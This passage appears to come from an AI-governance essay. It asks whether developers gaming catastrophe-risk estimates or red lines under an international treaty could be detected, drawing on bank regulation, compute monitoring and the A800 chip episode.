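Confidentiality makes it harder to prove to others that a risk estimate has been gamed. Plosser and Santos could compare the banks' estimates because they worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, but they could not publish the banks' names. An AI regulator might have convincing evidence about a developer that it could not show to a foreign government. A state that takes its own measurements, as the United States did from its embassy roofs and seismic stations, does not need the other side's cooperation. For AI, the equivalents would be intelligence about data centres and records of chip sales, which are better suited to checking limits on computing than to checking risk estimates.

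Gaming a risk estimate is easier to detect than gaming a red line in one situation, when the treaty itself fixes the scenarios, the baseline, the period and the minimum values. A developer that leaves out a required scenario has then broken the treaty's rules, and any government with a copy of the submission can see this without entering a data centre or agreeing with others on the true risk. If analysts can choose their own assumptions, it will be much easier to prove whether a developer crossed a red line than whether it gamed its estimate.

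Before any harm occurs, gaming is clearly easier to detect when the limit is on an observable quantity. Inspectors can count operations during a training run and test a model before its release. Backtesting an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe works only after a catastrophe. A regulator could compare a developer's estimate with others on the day it is submitted, but would first have to collect estimates for comparable models.

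Early detection also helps only if someone can act on it. The American government, for example, took a year to respond to the A800. With salami tactics, every step may be visible as it happens and still seem too small to justify a response. An international body that could see a developer approaching a red line would need authority to stop the work while the other parties were still debating it.
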